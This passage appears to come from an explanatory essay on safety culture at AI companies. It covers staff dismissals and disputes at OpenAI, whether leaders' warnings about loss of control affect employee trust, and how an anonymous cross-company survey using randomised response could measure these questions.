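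Whoever is right, cautious employees who remain may stop talking to outside evaluators altogether if they can't tell which action led to a dismissal. OpenAI could reduce their fear without discussing the three people by publishing precise rules on what staff may share with evaluators such as METR.

A similar dispute took place in 2024. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he was fired rather than just warned because he had sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. Two disputes are too few to establish a pattern, but employees who remember the first have less reason to accept the company's explanation of the second.

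### Why candour does not secure trust

News of the dismissals came after Jakub Pachocki's essay of 6 September and before Altman and Greg Brockman's post of 30 November, the company's two most candid public statements on loss of control. Candid statements from leaders are not enough to make staff trust a company on safety.

A chief executive who warns about AI's dangers may make conflict with employees more likely. Employees who hear that AI could escape human control can ask why the company is still racing to build it. Those whose leader promises only cures and cheap energy have no such statement to hold the leader to. The research on head nurses also suggests this, since trust depended on whether actions matched words.

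Hiring probably matters more. OpenAI and Anthropic recruited many people who were already worried about loss of control, partly by presenting themselves as places to work on it. Such people are more likely to notice a problem and to protest about it. With invented numbers, suppose that two companies each have 1,000 researchers:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers worried about loss of control | 400 | 20 |
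| Share of them who protest publicly | 1% | 5% |
| Public protests | 4 | 1 |

A newspaper reader who compares AI companies' safety cultures by counting employee protests could easily be wrong, because worried researchers may be more likely to protest at one company than at another. Journalists also follow OpenAI and Anthropic very closely, so complaints there are more likely to become public.

Leaders' words may still affect staff. Hubinger might have kept quiet at a company whose head dismissed the risk, and a leader who talks openly about the danger can make it easier for an engineer to mention it in a meeting. Such candour could also produce more public conflict. The known cases can't separate these effects, because there is no otherwise identical company whose leader stayed silent.

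### Companies with few complaints

Much less is known about staff at other companies, though Mills writes that AI researchers at Google have also resigned over safety.

Well-known Meta whistleblowers, such as Frances Haugen in 2021, mostly spoke about harm to children and other effects of social media. Since some Meta employees will risk going public, it is a little surprising that so few have done so about losing control of AI, though people who worry about superintelligence may have chosen to work elsewhere.

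Elon Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other executive, but in February 2026 *The Verge* quoted anonymous former employees of his company xAI who thought it neglected safety. Anonymous remarks by a few former employees are weak evidence, but they fit the view that a leader's warnings don't guarantee much about how the company works.

Evidence from China is even scarcer. Alibaba, where Wu's speeches have mostly promised benefits, seems to have had no prominent resignation over loss of control. Its researchers may be satisfied with its precautions. However, Beijing has told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval, and employees elsewhere may also think it unwise to criticise a national priority. They may also care more about other risks, such as the job losses that worried Chen Deli of DeepSeek.

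Silence at any company has at least three possible explanations, and they predict different answers from staff:

| Explanation for silence | Are staff worried about loss of control? | Do they think they can raise it safely? | What happens inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good practice | Some are | Yes | People raise concerns and managers act on them |
| Fear | Some are | No | People keep concerns to themselves |
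| Indifference | Few are | Most have never tried | Hardly anyone raises the subject |

Company policies are weak evidence for choosing between these explanations. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven AI companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after the controversy over its exit agreements. Publication lets staff and outsiders check the rules, but a policy has little effect if employees don't believe managers will follow it. OpenAI's dispute over the three dismissals came after it had published its policy.

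### What an anonymous survey would need to ask

There seems to be no published survey that compares safety culture across AI companies. An independent organisation could run one, asking the same questions in English, Chinese and other languages. It should include people who have left in the past two years, because the most dissatisfied employees may already be gone.

General questions such as "Does your company take safety seriously?" would mostly measure loyalty. Questions about recent events would be more useful:

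- The last time a safety check threatened a deadline, which one gave way?
- Have you had a serious safety concern in the past year, and was it about loss of control, misuse or something else?
- Did you tell anyone, and what happened to the concern and to you?
- Has working on safety helped or harmed the careers of people you know?
- What have your company's leaders said in public about loss of control, and does it match what you see at work?

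Employees would need good reason to believe that their answers were anonymous. A safety team may have only a dozen members, and a manager could guess who wrote what, so the organisers should not publish results for very small groups. For the most sensitive questions they could use a method called randomised response. Each person privately rolls a die. Someone who rolls a 1 answers "yes" whatever the truth, someone who rolls a 6 answers "no", and everyone else answers honestly. A "yes" then proves nothing about any individual, but the organisers can still estimate the true share, p, from the share who answer "yes", y:

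y = 1/6 + (2/3) × p, so p = 1.5 × (y − 1/6)

If 30% answer "yes" when asked whether a manager has discouraged them from raising a concern, the estimated share who have been discouraged is 1.5 × (0.30 − 0.167), or 20%. The protection makes the result less precise. With 400 respondents, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, compared with about 4 if everyone answered directly and honestly.

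Companies might refuse to take part, and those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to refuse. The organisers could contact employees without the companies' permission, but then they would reach fewer people, probably the more critical ones.

To find out whether leaders' public words affect how their staff treat safety, the survey would have to cover many teams and ask the same questions before and after a major speech or essay. The chief executive's words could not explain large differences between teams at the same company, since every team had heard the same ones. If answers changed after a speech in teams where nothing else had changed, that would be the first direct evidence of an effect.
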